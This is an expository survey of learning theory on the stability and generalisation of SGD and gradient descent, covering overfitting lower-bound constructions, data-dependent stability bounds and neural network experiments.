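One-pass SGD can be unstable on non-smooth convex losses and still learn well, because its current parameters don't depend on the next example it uses. SGD loses this protection after the first pass, and full-batch gradient descent never has it because its first step already uses the whole sample. For both multi-pass SGD and full-batch gradient descent, there are convex problems where the instability leads to a model that fits the training data but does badly on new data. Such a model must exist, and gradient steps must be able to reach it.

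### Feldman's function

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found the bad model while studying empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the rule of choosing a model with the lowest training loss. The construction starts with a large set U of unit vectors in d dimensions. Any two of them have an inner product of at most 1/2, so they are at least 60 degrees apart. At most d vectors can all be at right angles to each other, but at least 2^(d/6) can meet this looser condition, because two random vectors with entries ±1/√d are almost always close to perpendicular. At d = 240, the probability that their inner product exceeds 1/2 is less than one in ten trillion.

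Each example is a random subset V of U, which contains each vector with probability 1/2. For parameters w in the unit ball, the loss is

f(w; V) = max{1/2, max ⟨u, w⟩ over all u in V}.

This function is convex and 1-Lipschitz, and it equals 1/2 unless w points strongly in the direction of a vector in V. If w is in U, the loss is 1 on examples that contain w and 1/2 on all others.

Suppose a vector u is in none of the n training examples. The model w = u then has an empirical risk of 1/2, which is the minimum. But half of all new examples contain u, so the model's population risk is 3/4. The model w = 0 has a population risk of 1/2, so the excess risk of w = u is 1/4.

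With n = 20, a given vector appears in none of the training examples with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If U has 2⁴⁰ vectors, which fit into 240 dimensions, about a million of them are unseen. A set of 2²⁰ vectors fits into 120 dimensions and still contains an unseen vector with probability 63%. The older example of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues uses the coordinate axes as its directions, so it needs about a million dimensions for the same probability.

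In general, a bad minimiser probably exists whenever n is at most d/6. Smoothness does not remove it, since Feldman also gives a smooth version with an excess risk of 1/128. For smooth losses, the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues therefore works by limiting how quickly gradient steps can reach such a minimiser.

Gradient methods started at w = 0 never reach a bad model on Feldman's function. The loss is flat within a distance of 1/2 from the origin, so they stay at w = 0, which is a perfectly good model. Feldman left open whether a problem in so few dimensions could have a bad model as its only minimiser.

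### Steering gradient descent to a bad model

*SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) was the first paper to show that full-batch gradient descent can overfit in a realistic number of steps. Its construction combines the random bits of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues with the sideways pushes of Bassily and colleagues. In the Shalev-Shwartz example, gradient descent either stays at the origin or, in a version with a single bad minimiser, needs exponentially many steps to overfit. In the Bassily example, the run moves far from the origin, but every point it can reach does well on new data.

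In the combined problem, an example is a list of d fair random bits. Apart from some tiny offsets, the loss has three terms:

- the length of w after deleting the coordinates where the bit is 0;
- a very small linear term, whose gradient step raises a coordinate slightly if its bit is 0 and lowers it 2n times as strongly if its bit is 1;
- max{0, w₁, …, w_d}.

The first step of gradient descent averages the linear terms over the sample. A single 1 outweighs all the zeros, so a coordinate rises only if its bit is 0 in every training example. The signs of the coordinates after this step therefore show which directions no training example penalises.

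From then on, the third term lowers one of the raised coordinates by η at every step. The first term does not depend on these coordinates for any training example, so nothing raises them again. After T steps the parameters are about η√T from the origin. A new example has a 1 in about half of the lowered coordinates, so its loss is about 0.7η√T.

The loss can push the parameters towards an unseen direction only if they already contain information about the rest of the sample, because each gradient may depend only on the current parameters and a single example. Amir and colleagues note that even one-pass SGD would fail if an adversary could choose the slopes at kinks after looking at the whole sample. Under the actual rules it does not fail, because after its first step the parameters contain information about only one example, and about half of the later examples penalise the coordinates SGD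 lowers and push them back.

The theorem gives gradient descent an excess risk of at least order

η√T + 1/(ηT),

capped at a constant. The second term is the cost of training too little. The sum is smallest at η = T^(−3/4), where it is of order T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, an excess risk of 0.01 therefore takes 10⁸ steps. With 10,000 training examples, that is 10¹² gradient computations, compared with 10,000 for one-pass SGD.

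The stability analysis of Bassily and colleagues also required n² steps, and this result proves that full-batch gradient descent needs them. For smooth losses, Nikolakakis and colleagues found that the choice of batches does not change the order of the worst-case gap. For non-smooth losses, using one example at a time, and each only once, gives a much better worst-case guarantee on new data.

Weight decay does not improve the rate. With a penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² and the usual decreasing step sizes, Amir and colleagues prove an excess risk of at least order 1/(γ√T) + γ, which is again no better than T^(−1/4), whatever the choice of γ. Schliserman and colleagues report that Amir and colleagues later extended the result to every method that uses only full-batch gradients.

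The weakness of the construction is that it needs a very high dimension. It relies on T unseen coordinates, and each coordinate is unseen with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the theorem requires at least T · 2^(n+5) dimensions. This is about 670 million even for n = T = 20.

### From exponential to linear dimension

Schliserman and colleagues give every step its own copy of the space, as in their result on one-pass SGD, so that they can use Feldman's vectors instead of the coordinate axes. In each copy they replace the threshold 1/2 in Feldman's function with 3η/32, so that a single step can move the iterate out of the flat region.

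The first step of gradient descent stores the training sample in a separate set of coordinates. Another term in the loss is a maximum over all possible samples, and the largest entry is the one that matches the stored sample. The gradient of that entry points along a vector u₀ that none of the training examples contains, which moves the first copy slightly towards u₀.

A last term extends the movement to the remaining copies, one per step. Each step adds (η/2)u₀ to the next copy and subtracts (3η/8)u₀ from the current one, which leaves (η/8)u₀ there. The inner product of this remainder with u₀ is η/8, which is above the threshold of 3η/32, so a new example that contains u₀ has a higher loss. The inner product of u₀ with any other vector in the set is at most 1/8, so the remainder contributes at most η/64 on the training examples, which is below the threshold, and the training loss stays flat.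 Adding up the copies gives an excess risk of order η√T.

*The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) removes the copies. The unseen vector u₀ now has entries 0 and 1, and gradient descent builds it one coordinate at a time. In the construction of Bassily and colleagues, gradient descent can step along each coordinate only once, so the run stops after d steps. Livni adds terms that compare pairs of coordinates. When two neighbouring coordinates are equal, the next step raises one by η and lowers the other by η. This step is at right angles to the current position, so by Pythagoras the distance from the origin keeps growing like η√T. The coordinates end up as a staircase, which takes a number of steps proportional to d³ to build.

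The record also shrinks to a single coordinate, because each possible example is assigned a number chosen so that the average over the sample identifies the sample. For instance, if the kth kind of example had the number (n + 1)^(−k), the digits of the sum in base n + 1 would be the counts of each kind.

All three constructions give the rate η√T + 1/(ηT). They differ in size:

| Work | Directions | Where the sample is recorded | Dimension for T = n |
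|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | Coordinate axes | Signs of the coordinates | About n · 2^(n+5) |
| Schliserman and colleagues | Nearly perpendicular vectors, one copy per step | 2n² extra coordinates | About 180n² |
| Livni | Nearly perpendicular vectors, one copy | One extra coordinate | About 1,000n |

Livni's theorem also covers smaller dimensions. For T up to order d³, the excess risk is at least a constant times

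min{d/n, 1} · min{η√T, 1}.

With the standard settings η = 1/√T and T up to n^1.5, this leads to a rate of order d/n + 1/√n. Gradient descent then has no better worst-case guarantee than a rule that picks, from all the models that minimise the empirical risk, the one with the highest population risk. With a million examples and 1,000 parameters, d/n and 1/√n are both 0.001, so the dependence on d is harmless. With a million parameters, d/n is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

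One practical limit of these theorems is that "constant excess risk" only means that the excess risk does not shrink as n grows, and the constant can be very small. Amir and colleagues prove an excess risk of at least 1/48 for η = 1/√T, but the constant in Livni's theorem is about 1/139,000, for a loss that is 4-Lipschitz on the unit ball.

The other limit is numerical precision. In the constructions of Schliserman and colleagues and of Livni, an example is a random subset of exponentially many vectors. At n = 20 with 2²⁰ vectors, writing down one example exactly takes about a million bits. The proofs encode it in one or two coordinates, which requires unlimited precision. Real parameters usually have 32 bits or fewer, so these losses could not make a real training run overfit in this way, although the theorems are correct for exact arithmetic.

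### The second pass of SGD

SGD sees only one example per step, so its record of the training set is incomplete at first. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni show in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that one full pass is enough to complete this record. Their problem combines Feldman's function, a steering term like Livni's and a coordinate that records the examples and the number of steps so far. Apart from this coordinate, SGD spends the whole first pass at the origin, where the risk is as low as possible. At the start of the second pass the record is complete, and the gradients point towards a vector that no training example contains. No training example penalises movement in this direction, so SGD keeps moving towards that vector.

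They prove that after K ≥ 2 passes, with T = Kn steps, the excess risk is at least of order

η√T + 1/(ηT),

again capped at a constant, with probability at least 1/2. This holds for every way of ordering the examples, including a fresh shuffle before each pass, and takes about 512n dimensions. The upper bound from stability has the additional term ηT/n, which is no larger than η√T for up to n passes. The two bounds therefore match, up to constants, from the second pass to the nth.

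The next table shows the resulting worst-case excess risk for n = 10,000, without constants and capped at 1. The one-pass values use the classical rate η + 1/(ηn).

| Step size η | 1 pass | 2 passes | 10 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The step size η = 0.01 is the best choice for one pass but the worst for two. Retuning η for two passes helps only partly, because the lowest worst-case value is then about 0.17, eight times the single-pass value. Getting the worst-case value back to order 1/√n takes about n passes with η = n^(−3/2).

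As in the results for full-batch gradient descent, the bad distribution may depend on η and T. The constants are also small. For 34 or more passes, the proof guarantees an excess risk of at least about min{η√T, 1}/24,000. Even when η√T ≥ 1, where this bound is largest, the one-pass guarantee of 4/√n on a 4-Lipschitz loss falls below it only at about nine billion examples. The true excess risk may be higher than the bound, but the theorem shows how the error grows, not how large it is at ordinary sample sizes.

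Vansover-Hager and colleagues conclude that stability bounds are "ineffective during the first pass but become tight after the second pass". At η = 1/√n, the bound is vacuous after both the first and second passes, but the excess risk can be constant only after the second.

The behaviour of SGD during the second pass is still an open question. The lower bound applies only from the end of that pass, and neither stability nor the classical argument gives a useful upper bound for its early steps. However, an average over all parameter vectors cannot deteriorate at once. With η = 0.01, n = 10,000 and a 1-Lipschitz loss on the unit ball, the average excess risk over the first pass is at most 0.01, and no model in the ball has an excess risk above 2. After k steps of the second pass, the excess risk of the average is therefore at most (100 + 2k)/(10,000 + k), which is 0.03 for k = 100 and 0.19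 for k = 1,000. This bound reaches 1 just before the end of the pass. Nobody has determined whether overfitting can develop as quickly as this bound allows.

Vansover-Hager and colleagues also ask whether a similar failure can occur where uniform convergence holds, as for linear predictors with bounded weights. Uniform convergence keeps the generalisation gap small, so an excess risk that large would have to come from poor optimisation, whereas their own example relies on a large gap.

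With-replacement SGD reaches the same rate later because it takes longer to see every example. It has probably drawn them all after about n log n steps. The theorem applies from 2n log n steps, about 184,000 for n = 10,000. Koren and colleagues proved that with-replacement SGD is safe for the first n steps, so for this n neither result covers steps 10,000 to 184,000.

### When the only minimiser overfits

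Feldman's function has good minimisers as well as bad ones, so a typical model with a low training loss might still do well. Burla and Livni showed that this is not true of convex problems in general. In their 6n-dimensional problem, every near-minimiser of the empirical risk is probably bad, and the exact minimiser is unique. This answers the question that Feldman left open.

The construction uses a version of Feldman's function based on an error-correcting code. The code turns every list of 2n signs into a vector with 4n entries, called a codeword, and keeps the codewords far apart from each other. There are 2n kinds of example, all equally likely, so a sample of n examples misses at least half of the kinds. An example of kind i penalises the model for pointing along any codeword whose list has a plus in position i. One list has a minus for every kind in the sample and a plus for every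 other kind. No training example penalises its codeword, but at least half of new examples do.

The origin is still a minimiser, so the loss needs something that tilts it towards the bad codeword. A random linear term in each example's loss cannot do this, because the sample average of linear losses is close to the population average in every direction, and no fixed tilt can point towards every possible bad codeword at once.

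Burla and Livni instead add 2n coordinates that act as a message. A linear term pushes each of them up or down according to whether its kind is missing from the sample or present in it. A further term links the message m to the code part c of the parameters:

max{0, max over all lists v of a⟨v, m⟩ − b⟨G(v), c⟩},

where G(v) is the codeword of the list v, and a and b are small positive constants, with b much smaller than a. The largest entry is the one whose list matches the signs of the message. Its slope then pulls the code part towards the codeword of that list, which is exactly the bad one. The link is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. A small quadratic penalty makes the minimiser unique.

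This construction does not need extreme precision, because the message only has to record which of the 2n kinds occur and the smallest weights in the loss are of order n^(−3/2).

On such a problem, every model whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum also generalises poorly, so gradient descent overfits once ηT reaches order n^1.5. Ignoring constants, that is a million for n = 10,000. The only earlier lower bound for very long training, from Amir and colleagues, required ηT above about 2^(2n). For n = 20, the old threshold is about 10¹² and the new one, again ignoring constants, is about 90.

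For shorter training, Burla and Livni adapt the loss so that the run drifts towards the bad codeword while the message builds up. This gives the lower bound √(ηT/n^1.5) cited earlier for ηT above √n. Combined with Livni's result, in enough dimensions, the worst-case excess risk lies between

η√T + 1/(ηT) + √(ηT/n^1.5) and η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n,

up to constants. The two are furthest apart at ηT = n, where the last terms are n^(−1/4) and 1. If the steps are small enough for η√T to be negligible, that is the difference between 0.1 and 1 at n = 10,000.

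Livni had asked whether gradient descent can still learn in high dimensions when ηT/n is constant or larger, where the stability guarantee is vacuous. Burla and Livni's February 2026 bound shows that it cannot when ηT is of order n^1.5 or larger. When ηT is between n and n^1.5, it may still learn, but only at a rate slower than 1/√n. No later work appears to have closed the remaining gap.

A similar gap remains for strongly convex losses. For γ between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), they prove that the minimiser can have an excess risk of order 1/(γn^1.5), while stability gives an upper bound of order 1/(γn). At n = 10,000 and γ = 0.001, these are 0.001 and 0.1, ignoring constants. It is also unknown whether there is a problem on which every model with training loss within, say, 1/n of the minimum does badly on new data. No such problem exists for a tolerance of order 1/√n, because the minimiser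 with suitable weight decay is always that close to the minimum and does well on new data.

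## Averaging over the data instead of taking the worst case

The problems on which repeated passes cause overfitting use distributions designed to produce it. SGD may be far more stable on an easier distribution, but uniform stability does not depend on the distribution. In the averaging example at the start, uniform stability was the same for both coins, although their generalisation gaps differed by a factor of a hundred.

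On-average stability equals the expected generalisation gap, so it is smaller on easy data. Most proofs lose this advantage by replacing gradients and changes in loss with their largest possible values. Vary, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension*, trace the problem to the Lipschitz assumption, which bounds the change in loss on random examples by L times the distance between two runs.

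Averaging over which example is replaced gives the bound of Hardt and colleagues. On a smooth convex loss, replacing example i changes the final loss by at most 2L²η times the number of times SGD draws i. These counts sum to T, so the average of this bound over i is 2L²ηT/n on every dataset, as *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* shows. Improving the bound requires replacing L with something smaller.

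### Gradients that shrink with the loss

Lei and Ying replaced L with a quantity that depends on the current training loss. Suppose f is non-negative and β-smooth, and take one gradient step of size 1/β on an example z. Smoothness guarantees that the loss on z falls by at least ‖∇f(w; z)‖²/(2β). The loss cannot fall below zero, so

‖∇f(w; z)‖² ≤ 2β f(w; z).

The parabola βw²/2 meets this bound with equality. The bound implies that a model that fits an example well has a small gradient on it, so an SGD step on that example moves the parameters very little.

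Now run SGD on S and on S⁽ⁱ⁾, the sample with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example z′ᵢ. For convex losses and η ≤ 2/β, a step on a shared example still cannot push the runs apart. When SGD draws position i, the distance grows by at most η times the sum of the two gradient lengths, which is at most

η√(2β) · (√f(wₜ; zᵢ) + √f(w′ₜ; z′ᵢ)).

Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ come from the same distribution, the two square roots have the same expectation. Averaging over i then gives

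average distance ≤ (2√(2β) η/n) · Σ E√R_S(wₜ).

At each step, √(2βR_S(wₜ)) replaces the L in the earlier bound, 2LηT/n. If the training loss falls from 0.5 to 0.005, each later step adds a tenth as much to the bound on the distance between the runs.

Multiplying this distance by L to bound the gap would bring L back. Lei and Ying use smoothness again and work with the average squared distance, here called ε². The loss on zᵢ changes by at most the gradient on zᵢ times the distance, plus β/2 times the squared distance, which leads to

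gap ≤ √(2β E R_S) · ε + βε²/2,

where R_S is the training loss of the final model. Small gradients therefore help twice, because the runs separate less and a given separation changes the loss less. For the squared distance they obtain

ε² ≤ 8eβ(1 + T/n) · (η²/n) · Σ E R_S(wₜ).

The factor 1 + T/n reflects how often SGD draws the replaced example. When T is much smaller than n, SGD rarely draws it more than once. When T is larger, several draws can push the two runs apart in the same direction, so the squared distance between them can grow faster than the number of draws.

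The argument does not require a Lipschitz constant L, so it covers least squares on the whole space, where L is infinite. Lei and colleagues use the same sum of training losses to analyse momentum.

If even the best model has a positive loss R(w*), the training losses add up to about T·R(w*), and for long runs the bound on the generalisation gap is of order βR(w*)ηT/n. The bound still grows in proportion to training time, but a hundred times more slowly if R(w*) is 0.01 instead of 1.

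### When one model fits every example

A problem is realisable if a single model w* minimises the loss on every example. Linear regression with noiseless labels is a simple case. Subtracting the minimum from each example's loss makes f(w*; z) zero for every z, so the excess risk equals the population risk.

In this case the training losses have a finite sum. For η ≤ 1/(2β), convexity and the gradient inequality above give

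‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − η f(wₜ; z)

at every step, where z is the example SGD draws. Adding up the steps shows that the expected training losses sum to at most D²/η, where D is the initial distance to w*, however long training lasts. The average parameter vector therefore has a training loss of at most D²/(ηT), and ε² is at most 8eβD²(η/n + ηT/n²). Together these bound the excess risk by

2D²/(ηT) + 8eβ²D²(η/n + ηT/n²),

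which is of order 1/(ηT) + η/n + ηT/n². For general smooth convex losses the order was 1/(ηT) + ηT/n. The table compares the two for n = 1000 and η = 1, without constants, and adds the lower bound discussed below.

| ηT | General upper bound | Realisable upper bound | Realisable lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

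The best stopping time moves from ηT = √n to ηT = n, and the bound at that point improves from order 1/√n to order 1/n. With a constant step size, SGD can reach ηT = n in about n steps. Constants matter here too. With β = 1/2 and D = 1, the full bound at ηT = 1,000 is about 0.013. Lei and Ying show that the 1/n rate still holds if R(w*) is of order 1/n rather than zero.

The improvement depends on smoothness. The hinge loss has slope 1 up to its kink, so a small loss does not imply a small gradient. For the earlier family of losses from the hinge loss (α = 0) to smooth ones (α = 1), Lei and Ying prove an excess risk rate of n^(−(1+α)/2) in the realisable case, using n^(2/(1+α)) steps. At α = 1/2 and n = 10,000, this gives an excess risk of 0.001 after about 215,000 steps, ignoring constants. For the hinge loss it gives 0.01 after n² steps, which is no better than without realisability.

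A single pass doesn't require a stability argument. If each step uses a fresh example, the same sum bounds the population risk along the path, and the average parameter vector has an excess risk of at most D²/(ηn). The last parameter vector is harder to analyse. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, proved a rate of only about 1/√T at η = 1/β. Schliserman and Koren (October 2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, improved it to 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, for every constant step size below 2/β. Stability extends the guarantee to repeated passes.

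### Does longer training hurt in the realisable case?

The upper bound for the realisable case still grows once ηT passes n. Zhang, Teng and Zhang proved lower bounds for full-batch gradient descent and SGD to test whether the excess risk itself grows. The worst-case excess risk of both methods is of order 1/(ηT) + 1/n.

The term 1/(ηT) is the error from stopping early, and it arises even for a shallow quadratic loss with no randomness. The 1/n term is unavoidable, as a small example shows. Suppose each data point has zero loss for every w with probability 1 − 1/n, and loss (w − 1)²/2 with probability 1/n. The model w = 1 has zero loss on every data point, but with probability about 37% the sample contains no data point whose loss depends on w. Training that starts at w = 0 then stays there, however many steps it takes, and the population risk is 1/(2n).

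When ηT is at most n, the term ηT/n² is at most 1/n, and the upper and lower bounds match. For larger ηT, the upper bound exceeds the lower one, by a factor of about 100 at ηT = 100,000 and n = 1000.

Zhang, Teng and Zhang conjecture that the upper bound is the loose one. In the abstract of the conference version, *Generalization Lower Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025), they write that the gap between the upper and lower bounds indicates that longer training hurts in realisable problems. Such a gap cannot show this, and their conjecture, which they repeat in the same abstract, implies the opposite.

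The evidence is an analysis of one-dimensional problems and of linear regression. Every example's loss is lowest at w*, so in one dimension each step with η ≤ 1/β moves w towards w* and never past it. The loss on every example, seen or unseen, therefore never rises, so the excess risk at any time after ηT = n is at most its value at ηT = n.

For noiseless linear regression with inputs of length at most 1, a model trained from zero to convergence has an excess risk of at most D²/(2n) on average over sample sizes 0 to n − 1, whereas the general upper bound grows without limit as training continues. To see this, let wₖ be the model that training on k examples converges to, which is the part of w* in the span of the k inputs. Its loss on the next example is at most half of ‖wₖ₊₁‖² − ‖wₖ‖². These squared lengths never exceed D², so the expected population risks for the n sample sizes add up to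 at most D²/2.

Low-dimensional problems and linear predictors are too easy to settle the conjecture, because they satisfy uniform convergence on a bounded set and realisable problems in general do not. Feldman's function is realisable, since w = 0 minimises the loss on every example, but it still has minimisers of the training loss that generalise poorly, even if its kinks are slightly smoothed. A proof of the conjecture must therefore show that gradient steps do not reach such minimisers, and a counterexample would need smooth, realisable losses for which they do.

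No paper up to December 2026 appears to have done either. Schliserman and Koren's result bounds SGD's optimisation error, but it bounds the population risk only until SGD reuses an example. *Convex SGD* (2024) gives a guarantee for general smooth losses on a compact set without early stopping or strong convexity, but it does not address the 1/n rate of the realisable case.

### Curvature where training starts

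For non-convex losses, the bound grows because each shared step can multiply the distance between runs by 1 + ηβ. Lei and Ying's method replaces L with the training loss here too, but keeps the factor 1 + ηβ.

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tried to reduce this factor. How much shared steps push the runs apart depends on the curvature along their path, and β is only the largest possible value of that curvature. If the second derivatives of the loss change slowly, the curvature along the path is close to the curvature at the starting point w₀, plus a correction that depends on how far the run travels. For step sizes b/t, their on-average bound has the order T^(ζb/(1+ζb))/n, where ζ replaces β. ζ is small if w₀ lies in a flat region with low risk, which may happen when w₀ comes from a model trained on a related task.

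*Stability of SGD*, the paper by Zhang and colleagues that supplied the quadratic lower bounds, proves a version of the theorem that requires b to be at most 1/(8β² ln T²). T^(βb) is then at most e^(1/(16β)), which is 1.06 at β = 1. Even the worst-case curvature adds only 6% in that case, so replacing β with ζ saves almost nothing on its own. With β = 1 and T = 100,000, the step sizes add up to less than 0.07. Measuring curvature along the path is a sound idea, but the theorem mostly covers runs in which the parameters barely move.

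For convex losses, Kuzborskij and Lampert replaced one of the two factors of L in the usual bound with σ, a limit on the standard deviation of the gradients. Lei and Ying point out that this cannot produce the 1/n rate on realisable problems. The limit σ has to hold at every step, including the early ones, when the model still fits the data poorly. The bound is then of order 1/(ηT) + σLηT/n, and its minimum over ηT is of order 1/√n.

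### Curvature that the data supply

Many regression problems behave like strongly convex ones although no single example's loss is strongly convex. The squared loss (⟨w, x⟩ − y)²/2 curves only along x, but the average loss over the sample curves in every direction the inputs span. Steps on shared examples therefore bring the two runs closer together on average.

Zhang and colleagues measure this curvature by ξ, the least curvature of the average squared loss along any direction in the span of the inputs. For a loss f_y(⟨w, x⟩) whose second derivative as a function of ⟨w, x⟩ is at least γ, they add a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² and prove

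on-average stability ≤ 16L²R²/(ξγn),

where R is the greatest length of an input. The bound does not depend on T, and μ can be as small as order γ/n⁴, far too small to bias the model.

The theorem also requires η ≤ μ/(2β²R²), which undermines the point about tiny penalties. For n = 1000, β = γ = R = 1 and μ = 10⁻¹², the step size can be at most 5 · 10⁻¹³, so reaching ηT = 30 would take 60 billion passes over the data. In a shorter run, 2L²ηT/n is still small, so the stability bound is small anyway.

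For least squares the restriction is unnecessary. Lei and Ying analyse SGD on a ball without a penalty, with steps of 2/(σ(t + t₀)), where σ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix and t₀ is a constant. The distance between the runs is of order

1/(σn) + 1/(σ√(nT)),

so it falls to order 1/(σn) after about one pass and does not grow after that. Both results depend on well-spread inputs. For Gaussian inputs in d dimensions with many more examples than dimensions, R²/ξ is about d, which makes the bound of Zhang and colleagues of order d/n. They remove the dependence on training time but introduce one on the dimension.

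### Noise, curvature and effective dimension

Vary and colleagues replace the number of parameters with the effective dimension, tr(H⁻¹Σ), which depends on the data. Here H describes the curvature of the loss, and Σ is the covariance of the gradients over random examples. The effective dimension divides the gradient noise in each direction by the curvature there and adds up the results. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and curvature 1 in every direction. If the noise variance is 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in the other 990, the effective dimension is about 11. Dividing it by n = 10,000 gives 0.0011, compared with 0.1 for the parameter count.

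Preconditioned SGD multiplies every gradient by a fixed matrix P before taking a step. Optimisers such as Adam rescale directions in a similar way. In their study of preconditioned SGD, Vary and colleagues treat the gradient difference caused by a differing example as gradient noise, whose mean square depends on Σ, instead of bounding it by 2L.

This is simple in the first pass. In later passes, the parameters already depend on the examples, so the gradients on them no longer have the covariance Σ. Vary and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most proportional to the squared distance between the two runs. If n is large enough compared with how unevenly the loss curves, the contraction of each step absorbs the error. For plain SGD with a constant step size on strongly convex losses, the average squared distance is then of order

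tr(Σ) · (η/n + 1/n²),

for any number of steps.

With decreasing step sizes, the excess risk after at least n steps is at most of order tr(PΣ)/(rn), where r measures how strongly each preconditioned step contracts. The best choice of preconditioner, P = H⁻¹, gives a bound of order the effective dimension divided by n. No learning method can improve on this order for every distribution with the same H and Σ.

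For a poor P, the bound is loose late in training, because it still depends on P even though every preconditioner eventually leads to the single minimiser of a strongly convex empirical risk. Vary and colleagues therefore add a theorem for any algorithm that comes close to minimising the training loss. It allows non-convex losses if the squared gradient of the empirical risk is at least a constant multiple of the risk's excess over its minimum, which rules out poor local minima. It also assumes that the minimisers for two neighbouring samples are close together in a particular sense. The excess risk is then of the order of the optimisation error plus the effective dimension divided by n, for any P.

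### Why lower bounds for the average are scarce

Every lower bound on the expected gap also applies to on-average stability. For the linear loss from the smooth convex case, on-average stability is exactly ηT/n, but that example is a worst case over distributions. Few results show that a bound containing ζ, ξ or Σ is tight for each value of that quantity. Zhang and colleagues left such lower bounds as an open problem in 2021. Vary and colleagues prove one in terms of P, H and Σ, but it bounds the excess risk of a single pass. If all the gradient noise lies in the steepest direction, plain SGD with steps tuned to the shallowest direction has risk at least κ times the best rate, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature.

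A lower bound on uniform stability may use improbable datasets, but a lower bound for on-average stability requires typical samples to be sensitive to a typical replacement, and the change must affect the loss on the replacement itself. These two requirements conflict in the earlier cosine example, where a single example of type 1 can push the model off a hill. The uniform stability in that example is at least 0.011 with n = 10,000, T = 100,000 and steps of 2/t.

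Samples with a single type 1 example are common if type 1 has probability 1/n. The old and new examples then differ in type with probability at most 2/n, and the replacement changes nothing if their types match. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, on-average stability is at most 2/n = 0.0002. If type 1 is common instead, nearly every sample contains many type 1 examples, and replacing one hardly matters because the others still push the model off the hill.

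The linear loss avoids the conflict because each example moves the parameters in its own direction, so every replacement matters a little. Making that sensitivity harmful on a bounded set is much harder. The proof in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* first lets each gradient depend on the entire sample, then reproduces that dependence by encoding the examples in the parameters. A lower bound for a realisable problem would have to do the same with smooth losses that a single model minimises on every example, and the gradients of such losses shrink as the training loss falls.

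## Neural networks: what stability has been able to explain

Theorists designed the losses in the lower bounds to make SGD unstable, so we can infer little from them about networks trained on real data. Hardt and colleagues also measured the stability of real networks by training each one twice, on datasets that differ in a single example.

### Twin runs of real networks

Hardt and colleagues removed a random example from the training set and called the rest S. They made S′ by replacing a random element of S with the removed example. They then trained a network on each dataset using SGD with the same random seed. They recorded the distance between the two networks' weights in each layer every 100 updates, and the training and test errors after every epoch (one pass over the data).

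| Data | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | Batches of 60, best test error typically within five epochs |
| CIFAR-10 | Three convolutional layers, each followed by pooling | Constant step sizes, no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, test error below 20% |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | AlexNet | Data augmentation, regularisation and dropout |
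| Penn Treebank, 929,000 training words | A two-layer recurrent network (LSTM) with 200 units per layer | Batches of 20, no dropout |

Several results went in the direction the theory predicts. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. This held for both classification error and cross-entropy, the loss that SGD minimised. The gap usually rose along with the distance between the twin runs. On AlexNet, the weights drifted apart much faster when the differing example came at the start of each epoch than when it came at the end, which fits the burn-in argument. On ImageNet, model size mattered much less than step size.

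This evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiments compare step sizes after the same number of epochs, but a network that takes smaller steps has also fitted less of its training data, which alone keeps the gap small. Since the convex bound depends only on ηT, a sharper test would halve the step size and double the number of epochs. Distance and gap both grow during training, so they would move together even if neither caused the other. Each pair of runs also differs in one randomly chosen example, so the experiments measure typical sensitivity, whereas uniform stability concerns the worst case.

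The bounds were far too large. Hardt and colleagues found that the distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where their theory allowed exponential growth, and they called the bounds "pessimistic". If ηβ = 0.01 for the MNIST network, which takes 1,000 steps per epoch, the growth recursion allows the distance to increase by a factor of about 21,000 per epoch, or 4 · 10²¹ over five epochs. The distance does grow this fast in the earlier quadratic example, but it did not in the networks. None of the general bounds for non-convex losses was informative about the constant-step runs beyond the first epoch, because the theorem of Hardt and colleagues requires step sizes of c/t and Lei's bound is vacuous by then.

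### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, including Hardt and Recht, showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that no improvement in the proofs could make up this difference. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones, without changing the step sizes or other settings. The table gives accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points for training without weight decay or data augmentation.

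| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 86 | 14 | 90 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76 | 24 | 90 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52 | 48 | 90 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 51 | 49 | 89 |

Uniform stability bounds the expected generalisation gap from above for every data distribution, including the one that gives each image a random label. Inception has a gap of about 0.9 on that distribution, so the uniform stability of its training procedure, measured in classification error, is at least about 0.9. Uniform stability does not depend on the distribution, so it cannot give a bound below about 0.9 for Inception on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, where the true gap is 0.14.

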